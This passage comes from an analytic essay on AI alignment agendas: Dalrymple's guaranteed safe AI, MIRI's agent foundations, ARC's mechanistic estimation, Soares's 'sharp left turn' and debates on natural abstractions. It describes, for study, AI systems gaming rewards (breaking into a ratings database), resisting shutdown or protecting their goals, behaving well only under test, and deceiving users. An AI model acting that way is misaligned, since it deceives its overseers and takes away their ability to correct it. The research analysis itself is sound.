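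He divides the remaining risk roughly equally among five possibilities:

- He is wrong that AIs tend to become wise.
- Solar farms take the land that people need to grow food.
- Somebody uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country attacks with a military AI.
- Two strong coalitions of AIs go to war.

He is certain that biological humans will gradually lose power to AIs over the next century, and he doesn't think this is necessarily bad. Someone who agreed with all his predictions but counted a permanent loss of human control as a catastrophe would have to give a much higher number.

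### What a pause would reverse

A pause would address the claim that the work comes too late. If Dalrymple's original estimate was right, a five-year pause starting in 2027 would be long enough, even at the slow end of his range. On Leahy's estimate, the pause would have to last 25 to 55 years. A pause could not remove dangerous models that people had already downloaded, so a gatekeeper would still protect against fewer threats than Dalrymple first hoped.

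A pause in AI development would do less for the technical schedule. ARIA's money runs out at the end of 2027, and a pause would not change that. The programme now also depends on AI companies for abilities it once planned to develop itself. If a pause began before those abilities were good enough, someone would have to fund the cancelled machine-learning work.

A pause can't fix the failure of coordination, because countries would have to coordinate to pause. If Dalrymple is right that they won't, the extra years will not come. If a serious accident changed their minds, his original plan would make sense again, and the length of the research would affect whether countries kept the agreement as well as whether they reached it. In his game, a country with 10 years left to wait has more reason to stay in the agreement than a country with 25. If researchers kept postponing their finish date,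 countries would be more tempted to leave.

Dalrymple thinks the original plan is technically feasible. Given enough time, he would lock a superintelligence in a secure container and let it answer only questions that have one provably best answer, a safeguard Ammann also proposed. For example, he might ask it for a mask design and specify the cost, the weight and about 50 tie-breaking rules. He thinks such a container could hold for at least 20 or 30 years. Thousands or even hundreds of thousands of scientists would first have to audit the world model.

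He estimates that tasks of this kind produce 5% to 12% of economic output. If that roughly indicates the value the safe route would yield along the way, it is just enough to meet the 5% condition in his thesis. But the plan needs a superintelligence to put in the container. Countries could build the world model and the verification tools during a pause, but to complete the plan they would have to let at least one secure project develop more capable AI.

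## What do the records of MIRI and the Alignment Research Center show?

MIRI published a list of open problems in 2014, solved one of them within two years, and has since moved most of its effort out of alignment research. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, is still working on its agenda, and its clearest results have come since 2025.

### MIRI's list of problems

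Soares and Fallenstein's *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* divides the work into highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs, and value specification. MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014) lists six supporting papers, one for each main problem. MIRI later renamed the agenda "agent foundations".

| Problem | What it asks | Main result |
|---|---|---|
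| Realistic world-models | How can an agent reason about a world that contains the agent and is more complicated than it is? | Partial: reflective oracles let idealised agents model each other |
| Decision theory | Which action is best when other agents can predict what you will do? | Several proposals, but no agreed account of what would have happened if a program had given a different output |
| Logical uncertainty | How likely is a mathematical claim that nobody has had time to prove or refute? | Logical induction (2016) |
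| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict? | Partial: logical inductors learn to trust their own future beliefs |
| Corrigibility | How can designers build an agent that lets people correct it or shut it down? | The simple proposals failed |
| Value learning | How can an agent learn what people want? | Open |

### What a success looked like

Ordinary probability theory is no use for reasoning about logical uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. It therefore requires a claim such as "the googolth digit of π is a 7" to have a probability of 0 or 1. But nobody can calculate that digit, and a sensible person would put the probability at about 10%.

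Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI solved the problem in *Logical Induction* (2016) by imagining a market. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays 1 if the claim is true, and the share's price is the claim's probability. Every day a separate program proves a few more theorems, which settles some shares. The traders are all the programs that run reasonably fast (in polynomial time). A trader exploits the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A logical inductor is any method of setting prices that no such trader can exploit.

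Suppose the market prices every claim of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 0.3. A trader can sell one share at a time, collecting 0.3 for each and paying out 1 about a tenth of the time, for an average profit of 0.2. After 1,000 settled claims the trader is about 200 ahead and can carry on forever, so the market can't keep its price at 0.3. If the digits look random to every fast program, the price has to approach 0.1, even for digits that the market won't be able to calculate for a very long time.

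The researchers also gave an algorithm that sets such prices. On each day it simulates a growing list of traders, stops any trader that might lose more than a fixed budget, and combines the rest into one large trader. It then looks for prices at which this combined trader can gain almost nothing, whichever claims turn out to be true. A standard theorem guarantees that such prices exist, because the traders must adjust their orders smoothly as prices change.

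This one definition implied many properties that researchers had wanted separately. The prices settle over time, become consistent with each other in the limit, and come to reflect any pattern that a fast program could use to make money. Prices for claims about the market's own prices also become accurate, without the usual paradoxes of self-reference. Anyone with the right training can check the proofs, so the result was a milestone in the full sense.

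Logical induction was still a long way from a usable tool. The algorithm is far too slow to run on a real problem, and the definition doesn't limit how long the prices can take to become sensible. A market could set absurd prices for its first trillion days and still meet the definition. Kosoy's regret bounds are stricter in this respect, because they limit a learner's losses after a given number of rounds.

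### Why MIRI turned away from the list

MIRI changed direction only months after this success. According to MIRI, agent foundations was the main focus of its research from 2013 until 2017, when an "engineering-heavy" set of directions replaced it. MIRI kept most of the new work private, so outsiders couldn't judge it.

MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the new directions and said that the research leaders were mostly looking for more promising paths. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling the work back. Nate Soares, then executive director, told readers that the directions had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope to keep their main efforts there.

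Soares was talking about the programme that had replaced agent foundations, not agent foundations itself. MIRI was still supporting some foundational research. In the same update, MIRI named Garrabrant's work on Cartesian frames and Kosoy and Appel's infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting research it had written up publicly that year.

The larger retreat came in January 2024, when MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, wrote that the alignment field was very unlikely to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) said that public communication and policy were now the top priority. MIRI had become relatively more hopeful about international agreements that would halt frontier AI for a very long time. Later that year, a member of its communications team said that some alignment research continued, "though much less than before".

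A change in priorities explains MIRI's first change of direction, in 2017, since nothing had recently gone wrong with agent foundations. MIRI also cancelled a second agenda, on machine-learning systems, when the two researchers behind it left, according to Issawiki's *Agent foundations*, a page on a personal wiki. Money was not the problem in 2020, when MIRI described its funding as good and didn't run its usual winter fundraiser.

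Lack of time explains most of the 2024 decision, although "not quickly enough" combines a guess about how hard the problem is with a guess about the deadline. A problem that needs 30 more years of work could be solved in time if the deadline is 50 years away, but not if it is five. Bourgon's statement is also about the whole field, so we can't infer from it how long MIRI's own list would have taken.

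The case for intractability is weaker but not negligible. Nobody has shown that any of the other five problems is impossible, and Kosoy's agenda continues work on several of them. But there has been no success like logical induction on any of them in the ten years since. That is partly because few people were trying, though we can't tell from the record how much this mattered.

### Estimates that fall short of proof

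ARC hopes to predict what a neural network will do by reasoning from its weights, the numbers set during training, without first observing its behavior. A proof about a network with billions of weights is probably out of reach, so ARC uses heuristic arguments. A heuristic argument gives a best estimate and the reasons for it, and someone can change the estimate by pointing out an omitted consideration.

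The starting point is the presumption of independence, from a 2022 paper by Christiano and two colleagues. Unless we have a reason to think that two things are connected, we treat them as unconnected. Mathematicians often do this when they can't prove something. For example, they can use it to estimate how many pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13) there are in the 100,000 numbers after a million.

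1. About one number in 13.8 is prime in this range. If n and n + 2 were independent, both would be prime about once in 191 cases, which gives 524 pairs.
2. But if n is odd, so is n + 2. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to 1,048.
3. A prime in this range can't be a multiple of 3, and n and n + 2 both avoid multiples of 3 only a third of the time, compared with 4/9 if they were independent. The estimate falls to 786.
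4. The same correction for 5 brings it down to 737.

Correcting for every other prime in the same way gives about 690, the number the standard conjecture predicts. Mathematicians trust this kind of estimate even though nobody has proved that there are infinitely many twin primes.

Heuristic arguments are useful for safety only if surprising behaviour always has a reason that somebody could point out. The mathematician Timothy Gowers calls this idea the no-coincidence principle. In *A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), ARC researcher Eric Neyman turned it into a precise conjecture about reversible circuits, which are networks of simple logical operations that can be run backwards.

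Suppose such a circuit takes 30 bits and returns 30 bits. About a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit scrambles its input thoroughly, each of these has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros, so about 1,000 should. It would be an astonishing coincidence if none did. The conjecture is that every circuit for which none do, whatever its size, has a fairly short explanation that a fast program can check. To rule out empty explanations, the program must reject every proposed explanation for at least 99% of random circuits.

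The conjecture could be false, which is a strength, but nobody is likely to refute it outright. A refutation would have to prove that no such checking program exists. That would also settle a famous open question, by showing that some puzzles with no solution have no short proof that they are unsolvable. In practice, a strong argument against the conjecture would have to rely on unproved assumptions, as most of cryptography does.

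### Competing with random sampling

In 2025 ARC found a target that is much easier to test. ARC's *Competing with sampling* starts from a simple plan for safety training. Developers build a detector that labels an AI's outputs as catastrophic or not, then train the AI to minimize the probability of a catastrophic output. One obstacle is that this probability is hard to measure, because random tests will almost never find a catastrophe if catastrophes are rare.

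Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If somebody can show from the network's structure that the three are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating that probability by testing whole outputs would take roughly 10^18 samples, but estimating the probability of each condition separately would take about three million in total.

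ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network there is an estimator that can predict a network's average output from its weights and an explanation of their structure. Given the time it takes to run the network on N random inputs, the estimator's squared error should be no larger than that expected from averaging the N outputs. The explanation can be as long as the list of weights, and no human needs to be able to read it. Because the explanation could simply contain the answer, ARC also requires the estimator to handle questions chosen at random from a large family.

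The estimator also has to be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Imagine a network with 20-bit inputs that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. Sampling would put the average output at 1. If the explanation gives no reason to expect anything but 0 on the other inputs, a mechanistic estimator gives 100 / 2^20, or about 0.0001. This caution matters because the network might be an AI that behaves well only when it suspects a test. If the output really is always 1, ARC believes there is a short explanation of why, which the estimator would need to reach the right answer.

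ARC admits that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the principle as a whole is not yet a mathematical conjecture, though specific cases of it are. A researcher can propose an algorithm for one type of network, count its operations, and compare its errors with those of sampling. Neyman wrote that ARC previously had no particular benchmark for judging whether its methods were good enough.

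This is more than Kosoy and Wentworth can offer at present. Kosoy's theorems can be checked, but they don't yield predictions about neural networks. When Wentworth and Lorell's image editor worked less well than they had hoped, they couldn't tell whether the theory was at fault. ARC has also opened its benchmark to the public through a contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

### Results on random networks

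The first success came in 2025, on a problem in geometry. Several random flat cuts pass through the centre of a ball in many dimensions, and one side of each is chosen. The task is to estimate what share of the ball is on the chosen side of all the cuts. With ten cuts, the presumption of independence gives 1/1,024, but the true share depends on the angles between the cuts. ARC's algorithm adds one cut at a time and keeps a simple polynomial approximation of the region so far. ARC used the same method to estimate how often a random assignment satisfies a random logical formula.

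Wu, Lecomte and colleagues published the main result in May 2026, in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. They studied multilayer perceptrons, which are basic neural networks in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. They set the weights at random, as developers do before training, and estimated the average output for random inputs.

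A single unit shows why this can work. Its input follows a standard bell curve, and its output is the input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating it by sampling would take about 340,000 samples to get a typical error of 0.001. No such exact formula is available for a deep network, so the algorithm approximates each layer's activity and carries that description forward to the next layer. It describes the activity using cumulants, which are the averages, the variances and correlations, and further numbers that measure how far the activity departs from a bell curve. Tracking more cumulants takes more computation but reduces the error.

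Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of a fixed depth, their best algorithm reaches a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that the activation function, which turns a unit's input into its output, is a polynomial, and it guarantees an advantage only for sufficiently wide networks. In experiments with the more common activation function from the example above, four hidden layers and a width of 256, the algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they needed less than a hundredth as many operations as sampling.

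Rare outputs matter more for safety, but sampling is nearly useless for estimating the probability of events much rarer than one in N, where N is the number of samples. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that its algorithm, using about as much computation as sampling, sometimes came within 30% of the right answer for events 100 times rarer than one in N.

ARC reports that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has tuned them for real hardware. The researchers also trained one network to imitate another using only the algorithms' estimates. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

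Beating random sampling on rare events is also less impressive than it sounds. *ARC's Outperforming Random Sampling Explained* points out that simply guessing zero gives a tiny squared error. If an event happens once in a billion cases, that guess has a squared error of 10^−18, while a million random samples have an expected squared error of 10^−15. The guess's error is 1,000 times smaller even though it tells us nothing about the event, so the 30% relative error is better evidence than the squared errors are. *Low probability estimation* reports that in ARC's earlier work on small trained language models, its white-box methods, which look inside the model, beat plain sampling. But they lost to importance sampling, a more sophisticated method that looks for inputs likely to cause the event and then corrects the estimate for having favored them.

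### Results on trained networks

Random networks are the easy case because their activity stays close to a bell curve. Training can make some complicated departure from that curve important, and the algorithm would have to identify which departure to track. ARC compares its 2026 result to the base case of a proof by induction, with the much harder inductive step still to be done. That step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights.

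ARC's *AlgZoo*, a collection of very small trained networks, shows how hard it may be. The networks ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

The smallest network has 10 weights, handles lists of two numbers, and is wrong about once in 13,000 lists. The researchers worked out that error rate from the weights with a handful of calculations. The next has 32 weights and handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. They roughly matched sampling by exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights, and they think they almost fully understand the network.

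The third has 432 weights and handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy, but the researchers have so far explained only part of how it works. Some units calculate the largest number in the list with one entry left out. This is useful because leaving the 9 out of 3, 9, 7 gives 7, the second-largest. The researchers used this idea to build a network by hand that is 99% accurate. But most of the original network's other units are too densely connected to interpret this way, and the partial explanation doesn't give a good estimate of the network's accuracy.

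The random network in the 2026 experiments had about 330,000 weights, so the main obstacle seems to be the structure that training creates rather than size. Frontier models have a great deal of both. In a talk at the end of August, *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, Hilton (2026) still described matching sampling on these tiny networks as surprisingly difficult.

### What ARC still needs

Mike Winer of ARC listed the ingredients of a complete method in June 2026, speaking for himself and not for the whole organisation.

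| Ingredient | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Estimators for many kinds of network | Good results on random networks |
| Tools that detect structure during training and turn it into an explanation | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as users' questions | Little work so far, but now a series of well-defined problems |
| A precise statement of what to align the AI to | The most neglected part; ARC won't be able to test ideas for years |
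| Optional: detecting when an output looks good for the wrong reasons | Nobody has stated it as an exact conjecture |

Winer wrote that continued failure to find good examples for the second ingredient would be "a huge red flag". ARC wants to watch training as it happens because a finished network's structure might be hidden. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does, and the same could be true of a network's weights. An explanation built during training would avoid this problem, and ARC hopes that building it would take no more compute than the training itself.

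The fourth ingredient of ARC's agenda raises a problem that the other agendas share. An accurate estimate of the probability of catastrophe is only as useful as the definition of catastrophe, and ARC would face the same trouble with unspecified harms as Dalrymple's gatekeeper. Winer would prefer to aim for an AI that helps users according to their present wishes and leaves hard questions to their future judgement, without manipulating that judgement. Kosoy also designed PSI to avoid such manipulation.

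In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) explained why he had come back to run the organisation after working in government. He thinks ARC is making two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour, which he considers less than 50% likely. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and usually explained them by hand, so he hopes that an automated search could explain what training finds automatically.

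Overall, he gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. Like Bourgon's statement, this estimate reflects both the difficulty of the work and the deadline, so we can't tell what odds he would give ARC if it had 50 years. He also thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability that it will find out within 6 to 12 months. MIRI's statements included no such timeframe. The network with 432 weights is an obvious place to look for evidence, since ARC has said that matching sampling there would be a major breakthrough.

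## Would a finished theory hold for much more capable AI?

A theory that explains today's AI systems might fail for their successors. Soares argued in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that an AI's capabilities will at some point generalise much further than its alignment, meaning its skills will keep working in situations unlike its training but its good behaviour won't. He calls this a "sharp left turn". If he is right, an agenda could reach its end point without producing an AI that stays aligned.

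### Why skills might outrun aims

The argument goes roughly as follows.

1. An AI will eventually become good at subjects like physics, bioengineering and psychology without training for every task it can do. Humans reached the Moon although evolution never selected anyone for building rockets.
2. Skills transfer this well because the same ways of thinking work almost everywhere, and the world corrects mistakes in them. A false belief leads to wrong predictions, which lower an AI's score in training or spoil its plans later.
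3. Nothing comparable corrects an AI's aims. It can understand the world very well while pursuing any of a huge number of goals, including many that would have earned good scores in training.
4. New abilities bring new options. Goals that recommended the same actions in training can now recommend different ones.
5. A capable AI also has reasons to drop any trained habit that gets in the way of its goal, such as letting people switch it off.

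Suppose that in all 10,000 training cases for the AI that schedules deliveries, customers gave high ratings exactly when they got what they had asked for. If the AI mistakes a closed bridge for an open one, the lorry arrives late and the rating falls, so training corrects the mistake. But an AI whose goal is high ratings would do just as well in training as one whose goal is to give customers what they asked for. Someone who started with even odds on the two goals would still have even odds at the end, because evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if they predict it with different probabilities. If the AI then learns to break into the ratings database, it can get high ratings without giving customers what they asked for, so the two goals no longer favour the same actions.

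Training favours simple solutions, which helps networks learn general skills instead of memorising examples. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* argues that this bias is much less helpful for getting networks to act aligned. In the delivery example, "get high ratings" may well be the simpler goal.

Soares's main evidence is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on more of their genes, and it gave them hunger and sexual desire, which helped them do that at the time. When people became clever enough to understand genetic fitness, they invented contraception instead of adopting fitness as their goal.

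### The replies

Steven Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025), sets out the opposite case, which he credits to Beren Millidge and Quintin Pope. Knowing what you want is usually easier than knowing how to get it. For example, people can oppose making a plague without knowing how to make one. An AI that learned people's preferences would therefore have guidance about many things that nobody can do yet, and it could ask in doubtful cases. This is a good answer to the fourth step, but it assumes that the AI cares about those preferences rather than something that only matched them in training.

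Evolution is also a poor model of AI development, because nothing inspected people's minds as they evolved or supervised them after they became clever. Byrnes agrees, and instead uses a story about a designer called Ev, who gives humans drives such as a taste for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tests them in Africa 100,000 years ago and then leaves them alone. When she comes back, she finds ice cream, video games and birth control. Although she chose the drives carefully, she couldn't predict from them what people would do with new technology.

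Some critics think Ev should be fairly pleased, since humans haven't died out and most still want children. Others point out that AI developers give their systems far more guidance than Ev gave humans. A commenter under Byrnes's essay noted that human drives depend on simple signals like sweetness, because genes have little room for anything else. Language models learn from millions of descriptions of what people want and why. Goals expressed in concepts should carry over better to new situations.

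Developers may also get many chances to correct their mistakes. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), Jan Leike, who now leads an alignment team at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards with each new model. But he says researchers are still working "on easy mode" because the models aren't really superhuman yet.

Byrnes thinks much of the disagreement is about supervision. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month would come out knowing more mathematics, because they can generate ideas, reject the bad ones and build on the rest. If an AI does this alone, its options and concepts may change faster than anyone can respond, whereas people who stay involved in each round can say what they want as new options appear. In 2025 he thought public models couldn't yet generate and build on ideas this way to any significant degree. GPT-6 Astra's work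 with Kosoy and Pathak suggests newer models can do more of it, although people chose the problem.

I would not read Soares's argument as a forecast, because its third step is weaker than it looks. People are part of the world too, and they can correct an AI's aims as long as they can see what it is doing and it lets them. The argument does show that good behaviour in familiar situations is weak evidence about unfamiliar ones. But the argument is hard to test in advance, because Soares expects little further warning before the turn and doesn't count an AI's good answers to moral questions as evidence against him. One thing he says could change his mind is a technical understanding of intelligence, which Kosoy and Wentworth are trying to find.

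### Soares's verdict on other plans

In a second essay from 2022, Nate Soares went through other researchers' plans and asked whether each one dealt with this problem.

| Plan | His response |
|---|---|
| Train AIs to be truthful | Nobody knows how to keep a very capable AI directed at any chosen goal, even a simple one like making diamonds |
| Train a second system to report what the AI knows | The reports may fail once the AI invents new concepts, and a system able to keep up would need aligning too |
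| Use many narrow AI services | They will be too weak to matter, or one of them will contain the whole problem |
| Interpretability | Useful, but the tools would have to work on difficult concepts after the turn and let people redirect the AI |
| Natural abstractions | Success would solve a big part of the problem, but he doubts the main hypothesis |
| Theory by Kosoy, Garrabrant and others with MIRI's support | It could help with the hard parts, but might take a century at the pace of the previous decade |

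He wrote most of these as imaginary conversations and warned that he was probably misrepresenting people. His remarks on Kosoy's work are especially brief. The guess of a century assumes that three to six people are doing the work, and he thought that fifty people, or an early breakthrough, might shorten that time. The guess also predates most of Kosoy's regret theorems.

Soares doesn't consider alignment extraordinarily difficult. He compares it to other scientific fields that people have mastered, but complains that so few researchers work on the central problem. Both theoretical agendas do well by that standard because they address the central problem, though they could still fail.

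### Can a proof cover an AI that rewrites itself?

Part of Soares's argument doesn't apply to Kosoy's approach. Soares is worried about training, where developers reward good behaviour but don't choose the goal the system ends up with. In PSI the goal is part of the design, so learning more about the world should only make the AI better at finding out what its user wants. A regret bound also counts a learner's losses from the start, when it knows very little, so if the assumptions hold, the proof covers the AI both before and after it becomes capable.

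Self-modification is harder to cover. Suppose the AI replaces its code with a faster version that has a small error in how it infers the user's values. If it can't undo the change, it has fallen into a trap, and the agenda has no general solution for traps. A complete theory would have to treat self-modification as an action like any other, and prove that the AI would only make changes it had good reason to trust. MIRI worked on this problem, which it called Vingean reflection, and solved only part of it. Physicalist agents raise a further problem because they locate themselves in the universe by looking for their own source code. The theory would need to explain what such an agent should look for after it has changed that code.

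A proof might also be sound but apply only to an AI that nobody builds. Soares imagines Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, arguing that people will use any published method that makes AI both capable and aligned, because nobody wants a misaligned AI. That seems right if the method requires no extra money, time or computation. But if a proved design needed ten times as much computation as an ordinary neural network, a developer in a close race would be tempted to train the network, which the proof would not cover, and hope it turned out aligned.

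### Does a concept keep its meaning?

Suppose Wentworth's programme succeeds, engineers find the concept "what the customer asked for" inside a network, and the developers then train a much more capable successor. If the concept is a natural latent, the successor should still contain the information needed to recover it. But the translation theorem requires both systems to make the same predictions, and people mostly want a more capable AI because it predicts things the old one couldn't.

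A single concept can also turn out to cover two different goals. Byrnes imagines humans replacing their DNA with an artificial molecule that does the same job and never causes cancer. They have failed Ev if she wanted them to pass on their DNA, but done well if she wanted them to pass on genetic information in any form. She may never have chosen between these goals, because DNA was the only option when she designed humans.

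Stuart Armstrong, whose plan Soares also reviewed, calls this "model splintering". His group studied a small example using pictures of faces with words written on them. In the labelled pictures, the expression always matched the word. The algorithm then received unlabelled pictures where the two could differ, such as a smiling face with "SAD" written on it. It detected that the labels could refer to either the expression or the word, and it could ask a person which was meant. Soares thinks this is worth doing but doesn't see how it would help direct a very capable AI. The approach also requires the AI to notice the split and still be willing to ask.

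Engineers could search for the concept again in every new model, but Soares doubts they would keep up. He compares them to scientists who scan mammals' brains throughout evolution. The scientists might learn to decode vision very well, then find their tools useless when one species starts thinking about topology.

Retargeting would have to last as well. A critic of Wentworth's plan asked what it would take to retarget a human. After a century of neuroscience, it might be possible to make somebody work on a mathematics problem for ten minutes, but making them devote their life to it would be much harder, because their other habits, principles and relationships would pull them back. An AI might store its long-term goal in a single place, but if its goals are as spread out as a person's, engineers could change its current plan without changing what it does next year. Retargeting that did last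 could be dangerous if the engineers chose the wrong goal, because an AI with a stable goal has reason to protect it, whether or not the goal is good.

### Are human values natural abstractions?

Soares thinks aiming an AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it. Still, retargeting works only if the AI's concepts include a suitable target, or if engineers can build one from them.

The commenter who argued in 2025 that love and humour may not be natural concepts for an AI also argued that people's values change as they learn and reflect, in ways that depend on how human minds work. An AI with a perfect description of our current values could still develop them in a direction we never would. The commenter thought engineers would therefore need an indirect target, such as coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's term for, roughly, what humanity would want if people knew more and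 had thought for longer. The commenter doubted that an AI would learn such a complicated concept without being taught, or that anyone could make its planner pursue it.

Wentworth's preference for "user intention" partly avoids this, because an AI that only carries out people's requests can leave people to revise their own values. In 2023 he expected networks to learn roughly human concepts, but he gave only about a 10% chance that ordinary training with some trial and error would make them pursue what people want.

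A safe AI also may not need human values. Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* criticises a central argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He aims to control AIs' motives and options well enough to use their labour safely, which may be a lower standard.

### Is goodness a natural abstraction?

Dalrymple (known online as davidad) has made a much bolder claim, that goodness itself is a concept sufficiently capable minds will discover. He debated this in January 2026 with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects to help people coordinate on slowing AI, in *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*

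Dalrymple thinks that at some point between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the best language models grasped what it means to be good and stopped merely reflecting human opinion. He thinks this happened because the most efficient way to become capable is to learn almost every human concept, including moral ones, and then make those concepts more coherent. He accepts that models still often deceive their users, but compares them to a student who understands differentiation, makes mistakes in an exam and will improve with practice. He blames some of the bad behaviour on training that rewards models for passing coding tests.

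Alfour replies that neither people nor AIs have discovered any such concept. Our moral judgement works reasonably well close to everyday experience but fails badly outside it. He finds that models give contradictory answers to moral questions depending on the prompt, and he thinks they can learn what we consider good more easily than what is good. If so, their failures would become harder to notice as they get better at meeting our expectations.

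They also disagree about what history shows. Alfour argues that if morality were like calculus, we would have an agreed definition and whole classes of solved problems. Dalrymple answers that people could calculate the area of a circle centuries before anyone defined an integral, and he counts the rule of law and animal welfare as early moral solutions of this kind. Alfour thinks the many qualifications on even the right to life show how little we understand it.

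Dalrymple expects that by 2032 much of the confusion about what morality is, and about the classic moral dilemmas, will be gone. Alfour would be impressed by agreed solutions to lasting disputes such as abortion, or by reliable ways to solve coordination problems. These would be good tests, though a persuasive AI could also get people to agree on a wrong answer.

Until then, Dalrymple's evidence is hard for anyone else to use. He says question-and-answer benchmarks don't capture goodness at all, and that someone with more than 1,000 hours of experience can judge a new model in about two hours. Alfour objects that long conversations with a model also change the person judging it. Dalrymple concedes that he would have stayed away from language models if his own clear thinking were his only concern. The AI-written introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him also notes that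 a model would agree with him about goodness whether it had grasped something true or had only learned what wise-sounding people approve of.

Dalrymple's better evidence comes from research on emergent misalignment. Models trained on examples of insecure code also began to praise Hitler. He infers that models represent good and evil along a single direction, so training in one virtue should strengthen the others. This is a reason for optimism about current systems, and he said in *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism* (Vals and davidad, 2026) that he finds it unlikely that scaled-up language models would kill everyone. But he told The Cognitive Revolution that a sharp left turn would be "a completely different story", so he isn't offering this evidence as an answer to Soares.

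Dalrymple thinks AIs that improve themselves will get closer to goodness with less human interference, so he would rather let capabilities grow than freeze them now. But if Alfour is right, letting capabilities grow would give more power to systems whose moral understanding is no better than ours and may be less reliable.

### Checking the answer instead of the AI

Guaranteed safe AI depends much less on the AI's goals. Checking the certificate for the waste tank takes the same line of arithmetic whether a student or a superintelligence found it, and a false certificate fails the check even if a very capable AI produced it. The weak point is the world model, because a more capable AI would be better at finding plans that exploit whatever the model leaves out.

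Dalrymple thinks the physics, at least, would hold up. Scientists have tested their theories at energies and sizes far beyond those that matter to a power grid or a factory, so he doesn't expect a discovery to invalidate a model of infrastructure soon. The model also doesn't have to predict everything. It couldn't forecast the weather 15 years from now, but it might support a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1%. This argument is fairly convincing for machines but less so for people, whom a capable AI might manipulate in ways that nobody has modelled.

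The safest case is a task with only one acceptable answer. Dalrymple estimated, without giving a calculation, that such tasks produce 5% to 12% of GDP. Even the top of that range would leave 88% of the economy outside the method. Byrnes lists several fields where no outside check can settle whether an idea is right, including law, military strategy, macroeconomics and running a business. Nobody could write enough tie-breaking rules to identify the one best way to run a company, and an AI chief executive would have to keep solving problems that nobody had foreseen.

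We can't tell from a share of GDP whether the method covers the tasks that matter most for safety. Dalrymple gives a good example of one it might cover. Proving that a genetic sequence is harmless may be too hard, but people could prove that a factory's robots make only protective masks, then build such factories all over the world. He also thinks people can defend against cyberattacks more completely than against other kinds of attack.

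Byrnes's example is harder to handle this way. Governments already permit and fund research on dangerous viruses. An AI could help by persuading officials to stop, but if it can persuade people of true things, it can also persuade them of false ones. Its users would have to rely on its judgement, and nobody knows how to write a certificate for an AI's judgement.

Soares dismissed provable guarantees about artificial general intelligence as "silly" in 2022, and said he would call a system safe if it had less than a 50% chance of killing a billion people. His objection applies better to proofs about an AI's mind than to Dalrymple's proofs about what an AI produces. A proof about a mask factory could be useful even without any proof about the AI that designed it.

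### After the end points

If Kosoy completed her theory and proved PSI aligned, engineers would still have to show that their code was close enough to the mathematical design. Somebody would also have to decide which person the AI should serve and what it owes to everyone else, because a proof that it faithfully serves one person answers neither question.

Wentworth's end point would let engineers read an AI's concepts and change its goal. They would then need a target they were willing to commit to, tests that the change survived further training, and a way to correct the AI if they had chosen badly. Yudkowsky's "strawberry problem" combines these difficulties. It asks how to get an AI to put two strawberries, identical down to their cells, on a plate and then do nothing else. Copying the cells requires enormous skill, and getting the AI to pursue that task rather than another requires control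 over its goal. Getting it to stop requires corrigibility, which Wentworth lists among the problems he has yet to solve.

ARIA's original demonstration would leave the most work to do, because it covers only one narrow domain. Each new domain would need its own specification and an accurate enough model. Even if people completed these for every domain the strictest method can handle, that method would still exclude the tasks that make up most of the economy. People would have to keep powerful AI away from those tasks or find another way to trust it.

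## How much would extra decades raise the chance of completion?

Nobody can calculate this chance reliably, because none of the three agendas is complete and very few research programmes resemble them. Two simple models can show which assumptions matter. Their numerical inputs are illustrative, and none comes from the researchers.

### Eight years without completion

Suppose somebody initially gives an agenda a 50% chance of being completable. If it is completable, they expect it to take 20 years on average, with the same chance of success each year until it is finished. The chance that a completable agenda is still unfinished after t years is then e^(−t/20). Now suppose eight years pass without completion, about as long as Kosoy has worked on her agenda.

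1. A completable agenda would still be unfinished with probability e^(−8/20), or 0.67. An agenda that nobody can complete would certainly be unfinished.
2. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the agenda is completable falls from 0.5 to (0.5 × 0.67) / (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 1), or 0.40.
3. If it is completable, the chance of completion in the next 20 years is 1 − e^(−20/20), or 0.63.
4. The overall chance is 0.40 × 0.63, or about 25%.

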